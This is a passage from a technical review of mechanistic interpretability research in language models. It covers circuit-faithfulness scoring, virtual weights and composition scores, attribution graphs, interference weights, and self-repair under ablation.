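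|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 11.6% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 7.1% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 10.8% | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 1.74% | 0.86 |

Qwen's circuit is the smallest as a share of the model, but it has nine times as many edges as GPT-2 small's. The sizes also depend on the 0.85 threshold and on which sizes the researchers tried. Llama's circuit scores 0.07 above the threshold, so a smaller one might have passed.

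The best evidence for these rankings comes from direct intervention. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced circuit faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Punzo and colleagues also ablated other sets of 20 edges drawn from the top 200, and even the most damaging set left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher. This is much stronger evidence for the top of the ranking than for the thousands of edges below it. The circuits failed when both the sentences and the expected words changed, scoring 5% to 52% accuracy, while the full models still scored at least 84%.

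### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Punzo and colleagues, like most researchers, used circuit faithfulness to choose a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. The study covered four tasks with previously studied circuits in pretrained models and ten InterpBench tasks. It measured circuit faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then used another 100 to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer. The second test always used resample ablation. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

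To test the scoring separately from the search, the researchers first made altered circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others. Under resample ablation, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of circuits, depending on the task. Zero ablation was much less reliable. On Greater-Than, it raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. On one InterpBench task, it gave 72% of the altered circuits a higher score than the known circuit, even though these altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

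The researchers then compared circuits that automated methods had found, running each method 30 times per task. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges. These are the results for the four tasks in pretrained models, with the average loss in percentage points across misranked pairs:

| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
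|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The loss of 11.75 points is the largest for any method and type of ablation in this comparison. The losses under resample ablation are small. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of 1.10 points is about three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and some disagreement is inevitable because KL divergence compares whole sets of probabilities while the second test counts only final answers. Despite EAP-IG's high rate, its circuits gave the model's answer at least 99.7% of the time on the InterpBench tasks, whereas EAP's averaged only 26% on one task and 59% on another.

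*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes part of the problem to ablation itself, because it alters the inputs that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit. The researchers tested this on 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's values on some of the excluded edges, trying up to 50 random selections. This corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 pairs, and for 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough. This is good evidence that the altered inputs matter, although trying up to 50 selections might also overturn some correct rankings.

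### Choosing a circuit without a known answer

Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so a small lead in faithfulness is a weak reason to choose one circuit over another. A lead under zero ablation is an even weaker reason, since using it to choose between two circuits from the same method was only slightly better than guessing. Changing the faithfulness formula doesn't solve this. In 1,354 comparisons of circuits from automated methods in pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of these the loss was at least five points.

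Testing circuits on new prompts and comparing their answers with the model's would catch many of these mistakes. But a circuit can give the right answers without using the model's own method, so this test is better for ruling out a circuit than for confirming one. Intervening on individual edges, as in the animacy study, provides separate evidence, and a gradient-based ranking makes the list of edges short enough to test.

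Good results on ground-truth networks may not carry over to harder cases. Across all four automated methods, resample ablation misranked 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 18.0% in the pretrained models. *InterpBench* argues that its networks are a minimum test, because a method that fails on them will also fail on advanced language models. Real edge patching is a possible counterexample, since it failed on MIB's known circuit but did well on GPT-2 small.

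## Do the weights predict which connections matter?

A transformer's wiring rules out few connections, but its weights give the strength of each one, and researchers can read the weights without running the model. If the strong connections were also the important ones, researchers could find a circuit from the weights alone.

### Virtual weights

The weight file lists the output weights with which each component adds to the residual stream and the input weights with which each component reads from it, but it has no entry for the connection between, for example, an MLP in layer 2 and an attention head in layer 9. Elhage and colleagues calculate one by multiplying the two sets of weights. An earlier component with activations a and output weights W_O adds W_O a to the stream. A later component multiplies the whole stream by its input weights W_I, so the earlier component's share of that input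 is W_I W_O a. They call W_I W_O the virtual weight between the two components, because the components behave as if they were directly connected with that weight.

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and neuron A adds (2, 0, 1) to it for each unit of activation. Neuron B has input weights (1, 3, −2), so the virtual weight from A to B is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. Neuron C has input weights (1, 0, 1), so the virtual weight from A to C is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The wiring connects A to both neurons, but A directly affects only C. Rotating the stream's coordinates changes the individual weights but not the virtual weights.

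The calculation leaves out the rescaling before each component, and the amount of rescaling depends on the prompt. It also covers only the direct route from A to C. A signal from A that reaches C through another MLP passes through a nonlinear function, which no fixed product of weights describes.

### The composition score

An attention head has two combined matrices. W_OV, the product of its output and value weights, turns the vector of an attended token into what the head adds to the stream. W_QK, the product of its query and key weights, sets the attention scores: for a current token with vector x and an earlier token with vector y, the score is xᵀ W_QK y. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing x, by changing y, or by changing the vector that the later head moves. Elhage and colleagues define a composition score for each case, with head 1 before head 2:

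- Query: ‖W_QK,2ᵀ W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)
- Key: ‖W_QK,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)
- Value: ‖W_OV,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_OV,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the two separate norms keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it also removes information about size, so a head that adds very little to the stream can score as high as one that adds a lot.

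In a two-layer model without MLPs, the scores identified the connection from a previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads, which continue repeated text. Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug in their software had reordered the matrices before taking the norm. Reordering preserves some quantities but changes the norm. The corrected scores still showed this connection, along with others that the bug had hidden. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

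### One direction out of 64

The score worked less well in a larger model. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which path patching had already identified. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than heads chosen at random.

A perfect one-dimensional channel between two heads would raise the score too little to distinguish it from noise. A head in GPT-2 small reads from 64 directions of the 768-dimensional stream and writes to 64. For randomly oriented heads, the squared score averages 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Suppose one head writes equally to all its directions, another reads equally from all of its own, and one written direction exactly matches one read direction while the rest align only by chance. The match adds (1/64)² to the squared score, which raises the score from 0.036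 to 0.039.

Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into 64 components that each read from one direction and write to another. In the example, the matching component by itself would score 0.125. The real heads showed a similar pattern. S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. One component of such a head, when paired with a name-mover head, scored five standard deviations above the average for the S-inhibition head's components.

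Merullo and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring component from one S-inhibition head at a time. This generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7% to 14%, although the deletion had little effect for one of the four heads. Moving a head's output along one component's direction could also switch the name mover's attention between the first and second name, regardless of which was correct.

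They found such channels for query and value inputs but not for keys. They recovered most of the indirect-object circuit from the weights alone, starting from a component they knew to be important only because earlier researchers had run the patching experiments.

### Scoring every pair

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every possible connection in seven models without first choosing a behavior to explain. In GPT-2 small, this takes 15 seconds and includes the 28,512 connections between attention heads. Among the key connections, 55% scored at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% at least two below. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% fell on either side. Training evidently shapes most pairs of heads, so an above-chance score is too common to identify a circuit. Wang compared each connection with others of the same type that span the same number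 of layers, and kept the 1,051 that stood out.

A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five of the induction heads that behavioral tests had identified. Wang measured copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and recording how much better it predicted the second block than the first. These are the shares of that improvement that disappeared when Wang fixed different heads at their average outputs:

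| Heads ablated | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| The whole community (30 heads) | 94.7% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| 30 random heads, matched by layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The grouping clearly reflects something real about the model. The random sets are a weak comparison, though, because most of them probably left out most of the induction heads. Adding 25 random heads to the five induction heads would be a better test of what the rest of the community contributes. Wang also relied on the behavioral tests, not the weights, to know which community handles copying.

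Wang also pooled the scores to choose two directions in the residual stream. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models. In GPT-2 small, deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) by 1.6 nats. Deleting the top two directions in the model's recorded activations raised the loss by 7.0 nats and removed slightly less copying, so the weights gave the more selective pair. But in three Pythia models, deleting the pair chosen from the weights raised the loss by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so these models had lost most of their other abilities as well.

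### Combining weights with activations

A strong connection has no effect on a prompt where the sender is inactive. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) account for this by running the model once on the prompt and multiplying each component's output by the weights of later components. When the receiver is an attention head, they score the connection by the standard deviation, across tokens, of the sender's contribution to the attention scores. They use the standard deviation because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change where the head attends. When the receiver is an MLP, they use the size of the sender's contribution to the inputs of the MLP's neurons.

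To test these scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within each layer between a component's score and the damage to prediction was between 0.72 and 0.96. This agreement is strong, but the test measured each component's combined influence on all its receivers, not the influence of single edges. Some of the agreement may also be due to output size, since removing a larger output tends to do more damage.

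Chen and colleagues also used the graph to trace backward from GPT-2 small's answers on the indirect-object task. They recovered three known connections between types of attention head, each through the correct query, key or value input. The expected sending heads appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of third or better.

However, components in layer 0 received a lot of credit on every prompt, including prompts where no name was repeated. To tell them apart from the circuit, the researchers had to compare the two kinds of prompt, much as activation patching does. The known senders in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the prompts without a repeated name, while the layer 0 components appeared about as often on both.

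*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the composition score to cover indirect routes. The study used multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly until someone adds a misleading passage. In Llama-3 8B, it traced much of the change in answers to one attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only this head's original attention raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. One direction in the vectors of the option tokens largely controls where the head attends.

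Sun and colleagues then calculated how much of each earlier head's output lies along that direction by the time it reaches layer 17. To allow for the layers in between, they multiplied the head's weights by an average gradient estimated from 7,813 tokens of ordinary text. Scores were generally highest several layers before the decision, in the same broad regions where patching had the largest effects. Both scores and effects were small in the layers just before the decision. The result held across four model families, but it supports predictions about layers more than about individual heads.

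### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined weights and activations in a different way, using learned features as the nodes. They build a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates their outputs using features of which only a few are active at once.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they take.
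3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly.
4. Give each edge between features a strength equal to the sender's activation times the virtual weight.

With attention fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The virtual weight can therefore include routes through attention heads, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant. For example:

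| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total input | | | 1.0 |

Feature 3 has by far the largest virtual weight but contributes nothing, because it is inactive on this prompt. The error node has edges going out but none coming in, so whatever produced that 0.3 remains unexplained. Researchers then prune the weakest nodes and edges to make the graph readable.

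The graph describes a model with substitute parts, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the activation along a feature's direction in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Even when these tests succeed, the graph cannot explain why a head attended to one token and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed. It would therefore leave out the main function of the S-inhibition heads, a central step in the indirect-object circuit.

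### Why unrelated features have large weights

A single graph for all prompts, with edges that depend only on the weights, would be more useful. Interference weights are a major obstacle to building one. They arise because a model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so some features must share directions.

Take three features in a stream with two dimensions. They can be spaced 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A later layer has a detector for each feature, with input weights along the same direction. The virtual weights are the dot products of these vectors:

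| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the detectors receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the detectors replace negative numbers with zero, they output the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, so the weights of −0.5 have no effect on the output. If features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1, their detectors receive only 0.5 each. A model can therefore fit three features into two dimensions without error if no two are ever active together. But someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two.

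The problem grows as more features share the space. When n features share d dimensions in this way, the squared weights from a feature to all unrelated detectors sum to at least n/d − 1 on average, while the squared weight to its own detector is 1. In the example, this minimum is 0.5. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, it is 15, although each unrelated weight is typically only about 0.06.

### Looking for interference in a trained model

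Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, about 331 million in all. They count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, and they measured two properties to find out:

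- Effectiveness is how far removing the weight would shift the model's predicted probabilities, estimated as a KL divergence.
- Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss. A negative value means that the model does better without it.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes through the model lower the score of "utions" so much that this weight hardly matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

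Large weights can also be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. The weights are more confusing for a feature that responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancels them, much as A's two routes to C canceled in the three-node example. The feature depends on attention to earlier code tokens, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to those tokens.

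In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so a cutoff on effectiveness finds the most important connections but doesn't remove all the interference.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of the smallest weights did far more damage. This is direct evidence that a virtual weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, at least in this model.

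The remaining graph is much too large to read. Fifteen percent of 331 million is about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues estimate that retaining 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million. They doubt that ranking the weights better would help much and think that choosing better features is more promising.

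Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model. For larger models, researchers have used a substitute that requires less computation and gives a virtual weight less importance when its two features are rarely active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these were interference weights, but they had not measured the effects of removing them.

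Both measures depend on the text used to calculate them. An experimenter can also make an interference weight look like part of a circuit by activating an unused connection. In the 120-degree example, forcing feature 2 on while feature 1 is active halves the input to detector 1, but this would never happen in normal use if the two features never appear together.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

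These difficulties have affected what researchers work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team had moved toward work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already uses such methods in monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense.

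The difficulty of the original goal was one reason for the change. Lindsey also points out that investigations of misbehavior need answers now, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes inspecting their internal activity more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

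## Why can removing a component that matters change so little?

Researchers usually test whether a model relies on a component by removing it, which is called ablation. This test can mislead because removing a component that contributes strongly to an answer sometimes barely changes the answer. Another component may supply the same information, or later components may behave differently once the first one is gone.

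### AND gates, OR gates and adders

Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe such cases with logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Suppose a component has two inputs, each carrying either its clean value or a corrupted one. An AND gate works only when both inputs are clean, while an OR gate needs only one clean input. In an adder, each input contributes separately.

| Gate | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Effect of corrupting one | Effect of restoring one |
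|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting one input at a time misses OR gates, and restoring one at a time misses AND gates, as the last two columns show. Most automated searches corrupt edges in a clean run, so ACDC and Edge Pruning tend to keep only one input of an OR gate, and EAP finds neither input.

Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort edges by searching in both directions and comparing the two circuits. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the corrupting search, OR if it appears only in the restoring search, and adder if it appears in both. The two circuits need to be about the same size, or some adder edges will appear only in the larger one and get the wrong label.

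The AND, OR and adder labels were tested on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge did almost nothing. Removing a second AND edge added little to the damage from the first, while removing a second adder edge added a lot. The single-edge results partly follow from the labeling method, so the two-edge removals are the better test.

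In the circuit that ACDC found, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. With circuits of 1,000 edges, repeated runs of Edge Pruning differed by about 90 fewer edges when it searched in both directions than when it only corrupted edges. But the method can't show how common each gate is, because the proportions depend on the search algorithm. ACDC found similar numbers of AND gates, OR gates and adders, while Edge Pruning found mostly adders.

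Some gates fit none of the labels. In an "exclusive or" gate, corrupting or restoring a single input always changes the output, so the method would label both edges as adders, even though corrupting both together has no effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two circuits cannot identify such gates.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In a transformer, a redundant component may do little until another one is missing. The best-known examples are the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The right name's average lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much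 damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. Their method, CoAx, therefore measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

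CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation. The researchers then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing each set disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. The figure fell to 40%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

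To test whether this response maintains the answer, the researchers removed the name movers and held CoAx's eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, although that result varied widely. The evidence from other kinds of heads is weaker. Over 12 tests, the rank correlation between CoAx's scores and measured repair averaged 0.12. CoAx also requires researchers to know in advance which heads to remove.

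### Comparing direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response, which they named the Hydra effect, when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's total effect on the model's top answer with its direct effect. They measured the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits with the model's final matrix.

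For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation also removes whatever later layers compute from that layer's output.

Measuring the direct effects again after the ablation showed why. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed, but several of the late MLPs that oppose the top answer opposed it less strongly. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. Earlier researchers had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

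*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the comparison to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On average over a million tokens, Pythia-1B partly repaired the loss of many individual heads. But the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better with a head removed. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect barely predicted the damage from ablation.

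Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and dividing by the smaller size makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

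They also found neurons that normally subtract part of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head removes both changes, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

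Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into states that no prompt produces, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the experiment. But the size of the disturbance probably doesn't fully explain the repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured similar compensation in a vision model and found that it depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

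### Was the repair already there?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general has a single explanation, which is that it works through fixed couplings that already operate in the intact model. The neuron that subtracts 0.7, for example, follows the same rule before and after the ablation, and it subtracts nothing afterward only because there is nothing left to subtract from. Rushing and Nanda, by contrast, concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

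To test this, they varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different "doses" of their normal signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, the doses are:

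| Dose | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | unchanged |
| 0 | 4 | halfway between the two statements |
| −1 | 2 | value from the false statement |
| −2 | 0 | zero ablation |

Zero ablation in this example pushes the neuron past the value that indicates a false statement, so it does more than remove the signal. The dose under mean ablation usually averages close to 0, but it can be far from 0 on individual prompts. For one of GPT-2 small's name movers, it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

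With a fixed coupling γ, a later component's contribution follows a straight line, own + γ × dose, where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. If later components switched on only after serious damage, their contributions would instead stay flat as the dose fell and then rise sharply. A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model (dose 1), 1 at dose 0 and 4 at dose −1. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

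They fitted lines at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of the range over which a contribution varied. Of the 81 later directions they tested, most of them single neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, they varied two name movers. Of the ten indirect-object heads that come after these two, seven also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

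The weights partly predicted these couplings. In the four larger models, the researchers compared the output weights of the main neurons with the input weights of each later direction. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but they did not predict whether a direction would oppose the signal or reinforce it.

These results are good evidence against a sharp switch, but they don't establish that the response is exactly linear. The predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would give similar predictions. The responses level off beyond dose −1, and ablation can produce doses in that range. The main experiment also covered only one task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth.

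The evidence about backup heads is even weaker. The steepest slope in GPT-2 small, −0.89, is for a head that lowers the right name's score, while the steepest for any backup head is −0.13. Whether a linear response counts as repair also depends partly on the definition, because a backup head whose contribution rises linearly as the name movers weaken still supports the answer once they are removed.

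*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of component contributes to the repair. When ten heads that retrieve the right name were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 0.32 logits of this, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14. Weaker suppression therefore explains only part of the repair. The other components might still follow Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines, but this experiment did not test that.

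The balance also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed a similar amount of direct contribution from models of different sizes and then prevented some of the remaining heads from responding, by holding them at their original outputs. The table gives the results in logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the right name's lead | −0.07 | 0.58 |
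| Fall with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with suppressing heads held too | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, the damage was fully offset, mostly by weaker suppression. In the larger model, backup heads offset some of the damage, but most of it reached the output. Ablation therefore gave a better estimate of a head's direct contribution in the larger model on this task.

### A lesion study in Space Invaders

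In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a stranger result in a network of 19 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the network's connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Unlike a single pass through a transformer, this network can contain loops, so a neuron's output can feed back into it.

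Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other connection. Neuron 0 selects "no action". Input neuron −4 (the study gives inputs negative numbers) excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it.

| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Input from neuron −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
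| present | present | plays normally |
| removed | present | chooses "no action" too often |
| present | removed | plays normally |
| removed | removed | plays normally |

Removing the self-connection lets neuron 0 crowd out the other actions, but removing the input from neuron −4 as well fixes the problem. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and have observed it in cats and humans. This network did not learn after the lesions, so its recovery came entirely from its fixed wiring and weights.

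### Shapley values

Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to combine the results of many joint lesions. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. To calculate it for a network, start with every component removed and restore them one at a time in some order. Component i's contribution in that order is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S is the set of components already restored and v is the network's performance. The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. The values of all the components add up to the difference between the performance of the full network and that of the network with everything removed.

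Two components can be restored in only two orders. With an OR gate, the first input restored contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages ½. With an AND gate, the second input restored contributes 1. In the Space Invaders example, normal play counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the input from neuron −4 is restored first, it contributes −1, and the self-connection then contributes 1. If the self-connection is restored first, neither changes anything.

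| Components | Damage from removing each alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs of an OR gate | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Two inputs of an AND gate | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Self-connection, input from neuron −4 | 1, 0 | ½, −½ |

The Shapley value assigns credit to redundant inputs that single ablations miss, but it does not distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate. It also averages over networks with many parts missing, which may behave very differently from the intact network.

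In the full analysis, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, and neuron −4 had a negative one. Among connections, neuron 0's self-connection ranked highest, and the input from neuron −4 had a negative value, as in the example. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's rank to its self-connection. The four cases above explain the ranking of the connections better than they explain neuron 0's rank, because removing the neuron removes both connections at once.

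An exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance with every possible set of components, which means 2^N sets for N components. That is 524,288 sets for 19 neurons and about 4 × 10^47 for the 158 nodes in the standard graph of GPT-2 small. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the components, and larger samples gave consistent values. Using 1,000 orderings for GPT-2 small's nodes would take about 158,000 tests, each with many prompts.

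### Interactions among three or more components

A more direct way to find redundancy is to remove components separately and together, then compare the effects. For two components, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for an OR gate, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for an AND gate and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for an adder, so it distinguishes all three.

Testing components in pairs can still miss redundancy. If any one of three components can produce the answer, removing one or two does nothing, and every pairwise interaction is zero. The three-way interaction is the effect of removing all three, minus the summed effects of removing each pair, plus the summed effects of removing each component alone. If removing all three has an effect of 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads,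 which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million groups of four.

CoAx avoids testing all these groups by removing the same known set of heads in every test. Gong and colleagues prove that the resulting change in another head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with that set, including three-way and larger ones. Measuring this change takes only two runs per head on each batch of prompts, plus two shared runs. But it gives only the total, so opposite interactions can cancel, and it doesn't show which members of the set a backup head replaces.

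In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tries to map joint effects without starting from a known set. The method builds a directed simplicial complex, which extends a graph by letting a group of neurons point to a single target. It starts with pairs of neurons, then adds progressively larger groups. A group is added if suppressing its members together changes the target by more than a chosen margin, and if the complex already contains every smaller combination within the group.

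Bleher gradually changes the network's input until the group of neurons becomes inactive, rather than setting the neurons directly to zero. This keeps the network in states that some input can produce. But it also changes neurons in earlier layers, so a link can run from a later neuron to an earlier one, against the wiring. In one hand-built network, only 40% of the two-neuron links matched a direct connection. The links therefore show which neurons change together as the input changes, and an intervention on one neuron might not affect the other.

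The tests used tiny networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. Bleher reports several problems:

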